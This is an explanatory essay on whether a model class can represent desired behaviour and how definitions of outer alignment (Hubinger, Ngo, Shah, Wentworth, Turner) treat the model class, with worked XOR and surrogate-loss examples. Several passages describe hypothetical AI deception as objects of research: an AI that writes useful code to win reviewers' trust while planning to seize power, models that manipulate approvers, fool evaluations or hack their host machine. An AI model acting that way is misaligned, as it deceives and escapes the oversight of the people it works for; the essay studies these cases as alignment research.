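# Expressivity and outer alignment: whether a model class can represent the desired behaviour, and what follows

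## What does it mean for a model class to be able to represent a behaviour?

In machine learning, engineers choose a family of candidate programs and a way of scoring them, then run an automatic search for a program in the family that scores well. AI alignment is the study of how to build AI systems that try to do what people want, and part of it concerns whether a system that scores as well as possible will behave as its designers intended. That depends on which programs are in the family, because the search can only return one of them. If none of them behaves as intended, even the program with the best score will behave some other way.

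A model is a program with every adjustable number (its parameters, or weights) filled in, so that it turns each input into an output. The model class, H, is the set of all models that a given architecture and training set-up could in principle produce. Cotra, in *Supplement to “Why AI alignment could be hard”*, explains the idea using a template with blanks. In y = a·x + b, the blanks are a and b. Each choice of them gives one straight line, and the class is the set of all these lines. A neural network is a longer template of the same kind, sometimes with billions of blanks.

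The loss is the number that training reduces as far as possible, such as the share of wrong answers. The training distribution is the mix of situations that the training examples come from. Deployment is the model's use after training, when the mix may differ. For a system that acts step by step, such as a robot, the model is usually a policy, a rule that maps the current situation to an action or to probabilities over several actions. Engineers score a policy by its reward, which is loss with the sign reversed.

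*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) divides the alignment problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the loss and what the programmers want. It fails when a model can do very well on the loss and still do the wrong thing, though formal definitions differ in how they treat the model class. Inner alignment concerns the gap between the loss and the goal the trained model pursues, if it pursues one. It fails when the loss is right but training produces a model that aims at something else.

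A behaviour is representable in H (learning theorists also say realizable) if at least one member of H gives exactly the right output on every possible input. The expressivity of H is the range of behaviours representable in it. If the target behaviour is not among them, H is misspecified for that target. These definitions concern only inputs and outputs, and two models can behave identically but work quite differently inside. Hubinger and colleagues treat whether a network runs its own search as a question about internal structure, so expressivity alone does not settle it.

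### A case small enough to check by hand

Two switches, x1 and x2, can each be on (1) or off (0), and the desired output is 1 only when exactly one of them is on. This function is called exclusive or (XOR). The model class is the set of straight-line classifiers, each of which computes w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b and outputs 1 if the result is zero or more. Plotted on paper, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, and each classifier corresponds to a straight line with the inputs it labels 1 on one side.

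*The XOR Problem*, a chapter of a university course on neural networks, gives a short proof that no such line works. With both switches off, the output must be 0, so b is negative. With only one switch on, the output must be 1, so w1 + b and w2 + b are each at least zero. Adding these gives w1 + w2 + 2b at least zero, so w1 + w2 + b is at least −b, which is positive. But with both switches on, the output must be 0, which requires w1 + w2 + b to be negative.

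If the task is to output 1 when exactly one of two switches is on, a single straight line can classify three of the four cases correctly. The line x1 + x2 = 0.5 separates "at least one is on" from "both off", so it errs only when both switches are on. A network with one hidden layer, an intermediate row of units between input and output, can get all four right. One hidden unit uses this line to output 1 when at least one switch is on, another outputs 1 unless both are on, and the output unit gives 1 when both hidden units do.

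| x1 | x2 | Target | First hidden unit (also a best straight line) | Second hidden unit | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The straight-line class contains 14 of the 16 possible functions of two switches, lacking only exclusive or and its opposite. It has no single best member for this target. Four lines get three of the four cases right, and each gets a different case wrong. "Not both on", for example, errs when both switches are off. A loss that counts mistakes ranks all four lines equally, even if one of the mistakes would be far worse in practice than the others.

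### Where the excess loss comes from

When a trained model does worse than the best conceivable one, learning theorists divide the shortfall into parts. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, use the split that has become standard. Write R for a model's average loss over the whole training distribution, as opposed to the examples that the engineers happened to collect. The ideal is the function with the lowest R of all functions, inside H or out. The best in H is the member of H with the lowest R. The best on the sample is the member of H with the lowest average loss on the collected examples, and the trained model is what the training procedure actually returns. Then:

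R(trained) − R(ideal) = [R(best in H) − R(ideal)] + [R(best on the sample) − R(best in H)] + [R(trained) − R(best on the sample)]

The middle terms cancel, so this is an identity. The brackets are, in order, the approximation error (the class does not contain the ideal model), the estimation error (the data are finite and may be unrepresentative) and the optimisation error (training stops short of the best fit to the data).

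If the four switch cases are equally likely and the loss is the share of wrong answers, the ideal has R = 0 and the best straight line has R = 1/4. In the course chapter, the classical learning rule for such classifiers, which adjusts the weights after each mistake, goes through all four cases a hundred times and ends with weights near −0.05 and −0.07 and b at zero. A classifier with those weights is right only when both switches are on, so R = 3/4. Of that, 1/4 is approximation error and 1/2 is optimisation error. The estimation error is zero because the sample contained every case. Even the best training procedure could remove only the optimisation error, leaving R = 1/4.

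An example of estimation error needs a smaller sample. Suppose the hidden-layer network is trained on only the three cases in which the switches are not both on. Exclusive or fits them perfectly, and so does "at least one is on". If training returns the latter, the approximation and optimisation errors are both zero, but R is still 1/4, all of it estimation error.

Approximation error is the only term that measures what the class can represent. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, apply the same split to imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. They call the approximation term misspecification error, and stress that neither a better algorithm nor more computation reduces it. The choice of class also affects estimation error. Larger classes have smaller approximation error and higher estimation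 error, as Bottou and Bousquet note, because with more candidates a wrong one can more easily fit a finite sample. How strongly this applies to very large networks depends on how one measures the size of a class. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, review analyses that limit the magnitude of the weights instead of their number. These analyses can give meaningful guarantees even for networks with more parameters than training examples.

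For alignment, the split has two gaps. First, R is an average over the training distribution, so the approximation error can be zero even when the model class can't represent the target. If the two switches are never on together in training, a straight line fits perfectly there, and its error appears only in deployment. Second, the formula defines the ideal model by the loss. If the loss doesn't capture what people want, a model with zero excess loss can still behave in ways nobody wanted.

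### In the class, within reach, selected

The question of whether a network "can" do something may mean whether the model class includes the behaviour, whether training can reach it, or whether training selects it over the alternatives. A behaviour must be in the class for training to reach or select it, but being in the class guarantees neither.

A model class can include a function that training can't reliably find, as the history of exclusive or shows. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published their proof that networks without a hidden layer can't represent this function, because they can only separate inputs with a straight line. Networks with a hidden layer could already represent it, but *Breaking Through*, a later chapter of the same course, says nobody then had a broadly effective way to train them. Cotra raises the same possibility for far more ambitious systems. With the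 right weights, a network of manageable size might be capable of insightful policy analysis, yet gradient descent (the usual training method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the loss) might have an astronomically small chance of finding those weights. Cotra guessed, more hopefully, that training such networks could plausibly become affordable within decades.

Even when a model class can represent a behaviour and training can reach it, training may select a different one. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door, where every door in training happens to be red. "Go to the door" and "go to the red thing" then earn the same reward, but the two policies behave differently in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors. If both policies are in the class and within reach, the training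 reward cannot distinguish them, so which one training produces depends on the biases of the training procedure.

These failures can be hard to tell apart from a model's outputs alone. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) distinguish cases where a model family cannot represent a concept well from cases where it can, but the trained model is a poor fit. In one example, they asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model, how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly answered 1. Part of the difficulty is that such models receive text in chunks, here D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as single letters. Kalai and colleagues conclude that R1 is the better model for the task, which seems right. But we can't tell from V3's wrong answers whether the same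 model with different weights would have counted correctly without the written steps.

### Capacity, information and actions

If a model class really cannot represent a behaviour, its models may have too little capacity or computation, their inputs may lack the necessary information, or the necessary actions may be unavailable to them.

The straight-line classifier lacked capacity. It received both switches and could output both answers, so it needed only a hidden layer. Imitation learning can have the same problem. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) drops the assumption that the expert's policy lies in the learner's class, because experts often use richer representations than the learner. For each policy in the class, it takes the probability of departing from the expert at least once in an episode, in the worse of two environments. The lowest of these probabilities measures how misspecified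 the class is. A class can therefore be slightly misspecified, with a value of one in a thousand, or badly misspecified, with a value of one half.

Computation can limit even a very capable system. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decryption, where a question can be intractable for any program on a classical computer. What a model can compute when it runs is part of what defines H, while computation spent on training only helps to search H.

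No amount of capacity, however, makes up for missing information. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two words before it. Two equally likely openings, "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of", should be completed by "her mind" and "his mind" respectively. Both openings end in "out of", so the model must give "her" and "his" the same probabilities after either one, and it errs at least half the time however good its statistics are. This figure also follows from a general bound. With C answer choices, the error rate is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest error rate that any model in the class can achieve when classifying answers as valid or invalid. In this example, C is 2 and that lowest rate is 1/2, so the bound is 1/2.

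Whether such a loss counts as approximation error depends on what counts as the input. If the input is the whole opening, the ideal function makes no mistakes, so the trigram model's 50% error rate is all approximation error. If the input is only the last two words, the approximation error is zero, because even the ideal function is wrong half the time. A low approximation error is therefore not evidence that the inputs contain enough information for the task.

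Robotics has many real cases. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues mention human drivers at an intersection, who can read hand gestures that a self-driving car may not recognise, and walking robots whose training expert had information that exists only in simulation. In their other cases, the robot's body cannot perform the action. A humanoid robot may be unable to jump high enough to dunk a basketball, and better sensors or planning would not add the dunk to its policy class. Even demonstrations recorded on a robot of the same make and model can be impossible to reproduce, since wear and manufacturing faults change the lengths of a robot's parts.

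The available actions also affect how much a lack of information reduces performance. The bound for the trigram model assumes that each opening has exactly one valid completion. If "I don't know" also counts as valid, a model that can give that answer can avoid errors entirely, even though its inputs still do not determine the pronoun.

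## How do definitions of outer alignment treat the model class?

The oldest definition of outer alignment and two others all omit the model class, which is the set of models over which the loss is minimised. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues described outer alignment as aligning the specified loss with the intended goal. Evan Hubinger, the paper's lead author, gave much the same account in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. In notes for a Stanford course, the question is whether the objective captures what we actually want.

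Hubinger himself came to think that the 2019 wording was not well defined. In a forum post from early 2020, he asked what it takes for a loss to match a goal. If the goal is to maximise some quantity U, must the loss be −αU + β, for some constants α > 0 and β? Such a loss would rank models exactly as U does, even when both are averaged over many situations, so it would surely count as aligned. But Hubinger thought this standard was likely to be nearly impossible to meet.

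A second difficulty was that people care about the trained model, which depends on the architecture and the search procedure as well as the loss. For a particular training set-up, we could call a loss aligned if training with it produces aligned models. This definition takes the model class into account, because the set-up includes an architecture. But the result may not hold for a different architecture.

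Hubinger deliberately left out the architecture to judge the loss in isolation, because losses tend to outlast architectures as machine learning progresses. For example, researchers have aimed to classify images correctly for many years, but they soon replaced plain convolutional networks with networks that have residual connections, which let signals skip layers. Hubinger conceded that progress could make work on losses obsolete too.

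### Aligned at optimum

Hubinger's proposal was to look only at the models that do best. Let X be the set of possible inputs and Y the set of possible outputs. A model is a function f from X to Y, and the loss L assigns a number to each such function. Write L* for the lowest value of L(f) over all functions from X to Y. Then L is *outer aligned at optimum* if:

for every f: X → Y with L(f) = L*, f is trying to do what we want.

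The word "every" makes the definition strict, since a loss fails it if even one bad function ties for the lowest loss. In the maze example, "go to the door" and "go to the red thing" earn the same reward as long as all doors are red. If L covers only such mazes, both policies reach L* and the loss is not outer aligned at optimum. If L also covers mazes with blue doors, the policy that goes to red things does worse and no longer reaches L*.

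A loss satisfies the condition trivially when no function is optimal, as happens if the reward is the number that the model outputs, with no upper limit. A version of the definition for a limited class H must therefore also require that a best model in H exists.

A commenter asked why the definition needs the word "trying", since an optimal model would surely do what we want. Hubinger answered that even the best model may make honest mistakes. He had in mind HCH, an idealised tree of humans who answer questions by consulting further copies of the same tree. HCH is the ideal result of imitative amplification, which trains a model to imitate a human who can consult the model. The humans in the tree will make such mistakes, and Hubinger still wanted to count HCH as aligned.

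This leaves it unclear what it means for a function to try to do something, because a function from X to Y only pairs inputs with outputs and doesn't describe how a model works inside. Another commenter worried that a model could give perfect outputs and still do harm in some other way, such as by hacking the machine it runs on. Hubinger answered by counting every channel through which the model can affect the world as part of its output.

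Applying the definition requires knowing what the optimum looks like, and Hubinger used this requirement to argue for imitative amplification over approval-based amplification and debate. The optimum of imitative amplification is HCH, and we at least know that its parts are people. Approval-based amplification trains a model to maximise how much a human who consults the model would approve of its answer. The optimum there is a tree in which humans alternate with models that maximise approval, and those models might gain it through manipulation. In debate, two systems argue before a human judge. Nobody knows what perfect play looks like in that game, and false claims can be easier to defend than true ones.

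That is an advantage only if HCH is aligned, which several commenters doubted. One pointed out that human society also consists of humans and often does things that no single intelligent person would decide on. Another noted that HCH is trivially aligned if its humans are told to answer only simple arithmetic questions, so calling it aligned means little without specifying some level of ability.

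Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, says that imitative amplification would need a model that predicts perfectly on all possible inputs to arrive at HCH. That means infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. Of the three parts of the excess loss, infinite data removes the estimation error, infinite training time removes the optimisation error, and infinite size is supposed to remove the approximation error. Hubinger thus assumes away limited expressivity, among other things. Strictly, infinite size would not make up for any information that the humans in the tree can see and the model can't.

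### The class of all functions

In the discussion of Hubinger's post, Wei Dai asked whether a loss should technically be called outer aligned at optimum *with respect to some model class*. Hubinger agreed. He had used the class of all functions, which he called "obviously too large", because it made the definition fully general.

To see the effect of this choice in the exclusive-or task, let the loss be the share of wrong answers over the four switch cases. Among all 16 functions of two switches, only exclusive or has zero loss, so if exclusive or is what we want, the loss is outer aligned at optimum. This is true even if engineers use straight-line classifiers, none of which can reach zero loss. A definition relative to their model class would instead depend on the best straight-line classifiers, each of which gets a case wrong.

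In the same discussion, Hubinger assigned the objective, the loss and the environment to outer alignment, and the architecture, the optimisation procedure and the inductive biases to inner alignment. Inductive biases are the tendencies of a training set-up to favour some models over others that score equally well. Since the architecture determines what its models can compute, expressivity falls under inner alignment in this division.

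Replacing a small network with a large one therefore doesn't change whether the loss is outer aligned. An outer aligned loss also doesn't guarantee anything on its own about a particular network. Someone still has to show that the network can reach the optimum, or that it behaves acceptably when it can't.

Under this division, a model that misbehaves because no model in its class has the right behaviour counts as a failure of inner alignment. This is awkward because the 2019 paper used the term for trained models that pursue the wrong objective, and a straight-line classifier doesn't pursue an objective at all. Hubinger acknowledged that he was now using the terms more broadly than the paper had, though models with the wrong objective remained his main example.

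It also matters where a definition places the environment. A model from a limited class may have to get some inputs wrong to get others right, and how often each input comes up determines which errors add least to the average loss. If both switches are rarely on together, the best straight line gets that case wrong. The class of all functions avoids this trade-off because it includes exclusive or, which is right on every input. Hubinger listed the environment under outer alignment here, but he later said that his definition concerns only the objective, not the training process or the training data. That position is easier to defend when the model class includes all functions.

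### Perfect training and infinite data

*Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology* (Hubinger, November 2020) restated the definition so that an objective is outer aligned if all models that perform optimally on it "in the limit of perfect training and infinite data" are intent aligned. An agent is intent aligned if the best policy for its behavioural objective would take no actions that we would judge bad or dangerous. The behavioural objective is the goal that the agent appears to pursue. Hubinger describes it as the objective that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a goal from behaviour, would recover.

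This partly solves the puzzle about trying, since a mapping from inputs to outputs can at least have an apparent goal. One reader was still unsure what "perfect" inverse reinforcement learning would be. Many goals can fit the same behaviour, so the method would need a rule for choosing among them.

The new wording does not mention the model class. In a footnote to *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger explains that perfect training requires the model to have optimal loss on all data points it ever encounters, so finding the best model in H may not be enough. By that standard, nobody could perfectly train a straight-line classifier that encounters all four switch cases, however good the search. The definition therefore presupposes a class rich enough to handle correctly every case the model encounters.

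Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that any model only ever encounters finitely many data points, so a model that memorised the right answers to those points would score perfectly, whatever it did elsewhere. Ngo assumed that Hubinger meant all the points that the model *could* encounter. Hubinger replied that this condition was stronger than he needed, and harder to define, because it depends on situations that never occur. He only required the best answer on every input that the model ever receives, including in deployment.

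Another commenter thought this missed the point, because memorising the answers is still always a way to score perfectly. If memorisers are not intent aligned, no objective can be outer aligned under the definition.

The class of all functions necessarily includes a very large number of memorisers. For example, twenty on-off switches have 1,048,576 possible settings. Suppose that each setting has one right answer, yes or no, and that a model is given a million of the settings in its lifetime. The other 48,576 settings could each get either answer, so 2^48,576 different functions are right about everything the model is given, but only one of them is right about all the settings.

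A smaller class would contain fewer of these functions, but it might not include the one we want. For example, linear functions cannot represent exclusive or (XOR).

Hubinger's reply addresses part of the worry. If deployment counts, a memoriser gives the best answer to every input it ever receives, so with a good loss it never misbehaves. But whether it is intent aligned depends on its apparent goal, and a goal has implications for inputs that never came up. A table of answers with most of its rows empty may not have a goal. Under this reply, whether a loss is outer aligned also depends on which situations occur, so nobody could judge it in advance.

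Ngo's reading excludes incomplete tables, because a function that gives the best answer to every possible input has no empty rows. However, someone then has to say what the loss would be in situations that nobody has ever scored. That drawback seems acceptable for a definition that is supposed to judge a loss in isolation.

### Definitions without an optimum, and one that asks for more

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano also suspected that outer alignment was too vague. In *Low stakes alignment*, he concedes that "find a good objective" may not be a meaningful goal as it stands, and replaces it with the special case of solving alignment when decisions are low stakes, meaning that no small number of them matters much. If a model handles a new situation badly, little is lost, and engineers can use the new feedback to correct it before the mistakes add up. Researchers can then consider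 whether the objective is good separately from whether the model is reliable in every situation it might meet.

Christiano's assumption is about the world the system acts in and doesn't involve the optimum or the model class. But feedback can only correct a model if the class contains a better one. For example, a self-driving car that cannot perceive hand gestures will keep misreading them no matter how often someone marks the mistake.

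Other researchers prefer definitions that can be applied to a model after training. *Categorizing failures as "outer" or "inner" misalignment is often confused* (Shah, 2023) describes one based on the feedback given on the actual training data. A failure is outer if that feedback was bad, and inner if the feedback was good but the trained program generalised poorly. This definition does not require knowing what the reward would have been in situations that never arose in training. It also suggests a remedy for each type of failure, which is to fix the feedback if the failure is outer and to diversify the training data if it is inner.

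We need to decide what counts as bad feedback. Shah imagines an AI that writes changes to a computer program while human reviewers approve only the useful ones. The AI writes useful changes to gain the reviewers' trust and plans to seize power later. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs, the reviewers' feedback was good. If it means rewarding good outputs chosen for good reasons, their feedback was bad, and improving it would require them to examine the AI's reasoning. Shah does not recommend sorting failures this way, and thinks the two terms are more useful for structuring a plan to build aligned AI.

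The test does not depend on the model class. If all four switch cases are labelled correctly, the feedback is good whether the engineers use a straight line or a large network. A straight line makes errors on the training data itself, so "poor generalisation" doesn't describe its failure well either.

Judging a reward only by the training data also has a drawback, which a commenter illustrated with a small grid world. An agent trains on maps without lava, using a reward that mistakenly gives 100 points for stepping on lava. The mistake has no effect in training, but on a new map with lava, the agent walks into it to earn the points. If outer alignment concerns only the training maps, the reward counts as outer aligned, and the agent seems to be inner aligned too, since it is pursuing that reward. Under Shah's test, this would be a failure of generalisation, which is odd because the reward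 was wrong from the start.

Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* handles this case better by applying the original reward function to the new environment. When a policy behaves competently but undesirably there, a high reward means the reward function was wrong and the failure is outer, while a low reward means the failure is inner. Ngo classes incompetent behaviour as a capability failure instead, and this category would include many effects of a weak model class. The method works less well when the new environment is very different, because there may be many reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it.

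Ngo's refinement is to ask whether the training rewards or the inductive biases caused the misbehaviour, and to measure this by how much the rewards would have had to change to prevent it. If the model class contains no acceptable policy, no change to the rewards would have prevented it. By this measure, the inductive biases caused the misbehaviour, which agrees with Hubinger's decision to treat architecture as part of inner alignment.

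John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, requires much more of outer alignment. In his view, an objective is right only if its global minimum is what we want on all possible distributions of inputs. Given such an objective, inner alignment can fail only because training did not optimise fully. He also includes good generalisation by the training procedure in outer alignment, and says that the architecture must be robust to whatever shifts in the data we care about. His account therefore places the model class under outer alignment, while Hubinger's places it under inner alignment.

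A critic objected that training can never include everything that happens in deployment, so nearly every failure would count as an outer alignment failure. Wentworth accepted that one could separate the condition that the reward favours good policies on the deployment distribution from the condition that policies that do well in training also do well in deployment. He still held that a fully optimised system that met both conditions would be aligned. For that to be true with a limited model class, "fully optimised" has to mean more than being the best model in the class.

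The model class came up more directly when Wentworth and Hubinger argued about infinite data. Hubinger argued that in supervised learning (training on examples with known answers), perfect loss requires the right answer on every data point, so it doesn't matter how often each one comes up. Wentworth replied that this holds only if identical inputs always have the same answer. He gave the example of a system that predicts cancer from medical scans. A scan doesn't contain enough information to determine whether the patient has cancer, so with unlimited data the same image would sometimes come from a patient with cancer and sometimes from one without.

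Suppose that 60% of the patients with a certain image have cancer in the training data, but only 30% do in deployment. A model that minimises errors in training will answer "cancer" and be wrong for 70% of these patients in deployment, and more training data of the same kind won't help. Wentworth added that real learners treat many different images as the same, so the problem can arise even when no two images are identical. A model class can therefore cause this problem even where the full input would determine the answer.

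He said that avoiding all this requires assuming that the answer is a fixed function of the input and that this function is in the learner's space, meaning that the target is representable. He thought this assumption threw away everything that makes generalisation hard in practice. Hubinger said that was the point, because he wanted a definition of outer alignment that excluded such problems. They disagree partly about what a definition is for. Hubinger's definition poses a question about the loss alone, but anyone applying the answer to a real system also has to consider the model class.

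| Definition | What has to be right | On which inputs | Model class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording (2019) | The loss matches the intended goal | Unspecified | Not mentioned |
| Aligned at optimum | Every function with the lowest loss is trying to do what we want | All inputs that the loss covers | All functions |
| Perfect training and infinite data | Every optimal model is intent aligned | All inputs that the model ever meets | Not mentioned, but must be rich enough |
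| Low stakes | The objective is good, given that no few decisions matter much | Inputs as they arise | Not mentioned |
| Feedback on training data | The feedback is good | Training data only | Not mentioned |
| Right on every distribution | The global minimum is what we want | All possible distributions | Enters through the architecture |

"Expressivity" also has a second meaning. A survey of four approaches to inner alignment, posted on the Alignment Forum in July 2022, uses it to describe what a definition lets researchers say and test, which doesn't depend on how much the models it covers can compute. The survey criticizes the definition in terms of optimal models by this standard, because applying it would require knowing how a model behaves with infinite data and perfect training. That is impossible in principle, so no experiment can establish whether a loss is outer aligned under this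 definition.

### Does the optimum matter?

Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, thinks it is a mistake to call a loss aligned. Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* compares a loss to a chisel, which does not have to look like the statue. During training, the loss determines how the model's weights change. If engineers reward an agent for putting away trash, they strengthen the computations that led it to do so. This does not mean that the agent comes to care about the reward, or that the reward has to express everything the engineers want.

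Turner has also asked what we should expect to observe if someone announces a loss that is perfectly aligned with writing good novels. The announcement could mean that a model can get a low loss only by actually writing a good novel, that the loss is lowest for good novels in some mathematical idealisation of the task, or that training a model with this loss in a particular set-up produces one that writes good novels when asked. Hubinger's definition matches the second reading. The model class matters only to the third, which is also the one an engineer would most want to know about.

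Much of Turner's essay concerns a more ambitious plan, in which engineers write an objective that captures what people want and then train a model to pursue that objective. Hubinger sometimes describes outer alignment in a way that fits this plan, asking whether we would like a model that was trying to optimise for the loss. Turner objects that a model whose aim is to get high evaluations of its diamond-making does not have the aim of making diamonds, and will look for plans that fool the evaluation. Turner is 95% confident that any such objective will have flaws of this kind for a superintelligent system to find, and notes that nobody knows how to write a safe objective even for duplicating one strawberry and then doing nothing else.

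This does not refute the definition in terms of the optimum, because a model can have the lowest possible loss without caring about the loss, as a perfect imitation of HCH would. But the comparison with a chisel does raise a problem for the definition, because training may never get near the optimum. The resulting model could then be good even if the optimum is terrible, or bad even if the optimum is perfect. As evidence that this can go well, Turner points out that people acquire their values with the help of the brain's reward circuitry and do not end up caring only about its signals. That is a single case, and an AI's training may not resemble it closely.

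Hubinger agrees that practical training never reaches the lowest possible loss, but still cares about the optimum because of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once someone optimises hard for the measure. A loss may work well with today's models and then fail with more capable ones, which lower it in ways nobody wanted. If the loss is aligned at optimum, a model that reached the lowest possible loss would at least be a good one.

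Hubinger thinks this almost rules out two forms of the problem: a measure breaking down at extreme values, and reliance on a measure that was only correlated with the goal. A noisy measure can still favour lucky errors before training reaches the optimum, and a model with its own aims can still exploit the measure. Before the optimum, a model may also pursue a proxy, or behave well only to deceive its trainers.

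How much reassurance this offers depends on how close real models come to the optimum and where they still err. A model with an excess error rate of only one in a million can still give a catastrophic answer when it errs. Training can also bring a model only as close to L* as its class H allows. If H is too small to contain a model that reaches L*, Hubinger's definition implies nothing about how even the best model in H behaves.

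## How expressive must a model class be for an aligned loss to stay aligned?

Wei Dai's question suggests a version of Hubinger's definition that compares only the models in H. A loss L is *outer aligned relative to H* if:

some model in H has the lowest loss of any model in H, and every model in H with that loss is trying to do what we want.

Suppose L is aligned over all functions, and H contains at least one global minimiser, meaning a model that achieves L*, the lowest loss of any function. Then L is also aligned relative to H. Since some model in H has loss L* and no function has a lower loss, every best model in H must also have loss L*. Every best model in H is therefore a global minimiser, and so is aligned.

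H can therefore be small. A network with two hidden units is enough for exclusive or. H can also contain any number of misaligned models, because each has a loss above L*.

It is not enough for H to contain an aligned model, however. Consider four models:

| Model | Aligned? | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | 0 |
| b | No | 1 |
| c | Yes | 2 |
| d | No | −1 |

A loss is aligned at the optimum if the models with the lowest loss are good, regardless of how it orders the rest. Suppose model a has the lowest loss, followed by b and then c, and that a and c are good but b is bad. Training that finds the lowest loss picks a if the architecture can produce it. Otherwise it picks b, even though c is still available. A policy that imitates an expert it cannot match is in this position, because training can only select among imperfect copies.

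Adding d to the full set makes d rank first under the loss. The same can happen when a larger class includes a model that scores well because of a flaw in the loss. This doesn't contradict the proof, because a loss that ranks d first was never aligned over all functions.

The loss is aligned relative to {c}, misaligned relative to {b, c}, aligned relative to {a, b, c} and misaligned relative to {a, b, c, d}. So there is no general rule that larger or smaller classes are safer. The class {c} also shows that a loss can be aligned relative to H even if H contains no global minimiser.

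If the model class H contains no aligned model, no loss is aligned relative to H, because whichever model in H minimises the loss is misaligned. Engineers then have to change the class, for example by giving the model more capacity, better inputs or additional actions.

### Losses that stand in for the error rate

Learning theorists have studied a closely related problem in classification. Engineers usually want a classifier with a low error rate, but the error rate is hard to minimise directly because almost every small change to the weights leaves it unchanged, which gives gradient descent no direction to follow. They instead minimise a surrogate loss, which is easier to optimise, and hope that the resulting classifier also has a low error rate. Because the goal is defined exactly, theorists can prove when minimising the surrogate achieves it.

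Let each case x have a label y, either +1 or −1. The model computes a score f(x) and predicts its sign. The margin, z = y·f(x), is positive when the prediction is right. A margin loss φ(z) depends only on the margin. Common choices are the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z), the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−z)) and the squared loss (1 − z)². All three are convex, meaning their slope never decreases as z increases.

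Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, settled the matter for the class of all functions. They proved that minimising a convex margin loss leads to the lowest possible error rate, whatever the data, exactly when the loss has a well-defined negative slope at zero. Theorists call such a loss consistent. If R is the error rate, R_φ the average surrogate loss, and a star marks the lowest value over all functions, then:

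ψ(R(f) − R*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ*

The function ψ(θ) is θ for the hinge loss and θ² for the squared loss. An excess surrogate loss of 0.01 therefore guarantees an excess error rate of at most 0.01 with the hinge loss and at most 0.1 with the squared loss.

The proof considers one input at a time. If 70% of the cases with a certain input have the label +1, a consistent loss is lower at some positive score than at any negative score. An unrestricted function can give each input its own best score, so it predicts the more common label for every input.

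The slope condition excludes some plausible losses. Bartlett and colleagues give one that equals e^(−z) for positive margins and e^(−2z) for negative ones. It is convex and always decreasing, but it has a kink at zero. If 40% of the cases with a given input have the label +1, the average loss for that input is lowest at a score of zero, which doesn't indicate that −1 is the more common label.

### When one weight sets every score

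A limited model class may not allow each case's score to be set separately. Suppose 90% of cases have x = 1 and the label +1, while 10% have x = 10 and the label −1. The model computes wx and predicts its sign, so w is the only adjustable number. Any positive w classifies the first group correctly and the second incorrectly, for an error rate of 10%, while any negative w does the reverse, for an error rate of 90%.

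The average squared loss is 0.9(1 − w)² + 0.1(1 + 10w)², which simplifies to 10.9w² + 0.2w + 1. Its slope is 21.8w + 0.2, so the minimum is at w = −0.2/21.8, or about −0.009. Minimising the squared loss therefore gives a classifier that is wrong on 90% of cases, although the class contains one that is wrong on only 10%.

Changing to another standard loss doesn't help. For a convex margin loss φ, the average is 0.9φ(w) + 0.1φ(−10w). Its slope at w = 0 is:

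0.9φ′(0) − φ′(0) = −0.1φ′(0)

If φ decreases at zero, φ′(0) is negative and this slope is positive. A slightly negative w then gives a lower loss than w = 0. Because the loss is convex, no positive w can improve on w = 0, so every minimiser is negative. The minimiser is −0.1 for the hinge loss and about −0.018 for the logistic loss.

The smaller group determines the sign of w because x = 10 multiplies any change in w by ten. Its influence on w is 0.1 × 10 = 1, compared with 0.9 for the larger group. The two influences are equal when the smaller group makes up 1/11 of the cases, or about 9.1%. If it made up 9%, minimizing the same losses would give a positive w, which errs on only 9% of cases. Increasing the smaller group's share from 9% to 10% therefore raises the error rate from 9% to 90%.

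An unrestricted function would give x = 1 a score of +1 and x = 10 a score of −1, and make no errors. A function with one more adjustable number, wx + b, can do the same, since w = −2/9 and b = 11/9 give exactly those scores and a squared loss of zero. This larger class contains a global minimiser, so the one-line proof applies to it.

But adding a constant doesn't always prevent this failure. In *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012) construct a similar one for linear classifiers that already have a constant. In a version of their example, 49% of cases lie at x = 0.01 with the label +1 and 49% at x = −0.01 with the label −1. Another 1% lie at x = 1 with the label −1, and the last 1% at x = −1 with the label +1. Predicting the sign of x is wrong on 2% of cases. Minimizing the logistic loss gives the opposite rule,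 which is wrong on 98%, because the two rare groups are a hundred times further from zero. Ben-David and colleagues make the rare groups rarer and move the common ones closer to zero to show that no convex loss can guarantee an error rate below 100% just because a good linear classifier exists.

Their positive result requires the good classifier to be right by a clear margin. The inputs are scaled so that none is further than 1 from zero. If a linear classifier with weights of length at most B gives all but a share ν of cases a margin of at least 1, then minimising the hinge loss yields an error rate of at most (B + 1)ν. When this bound is below one half, no convex loss can improve on it by more than a factor of two.

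In the 90/10 case, rescaling puts the larger group at 0.1 and the smaller group at 1. The larger group needs w = 10 for a margin of 1, so the bound is 11 × 10% = 110%, which guarantees nothing. If the smaller group made up only 1% of cases, the bound would be 11%.

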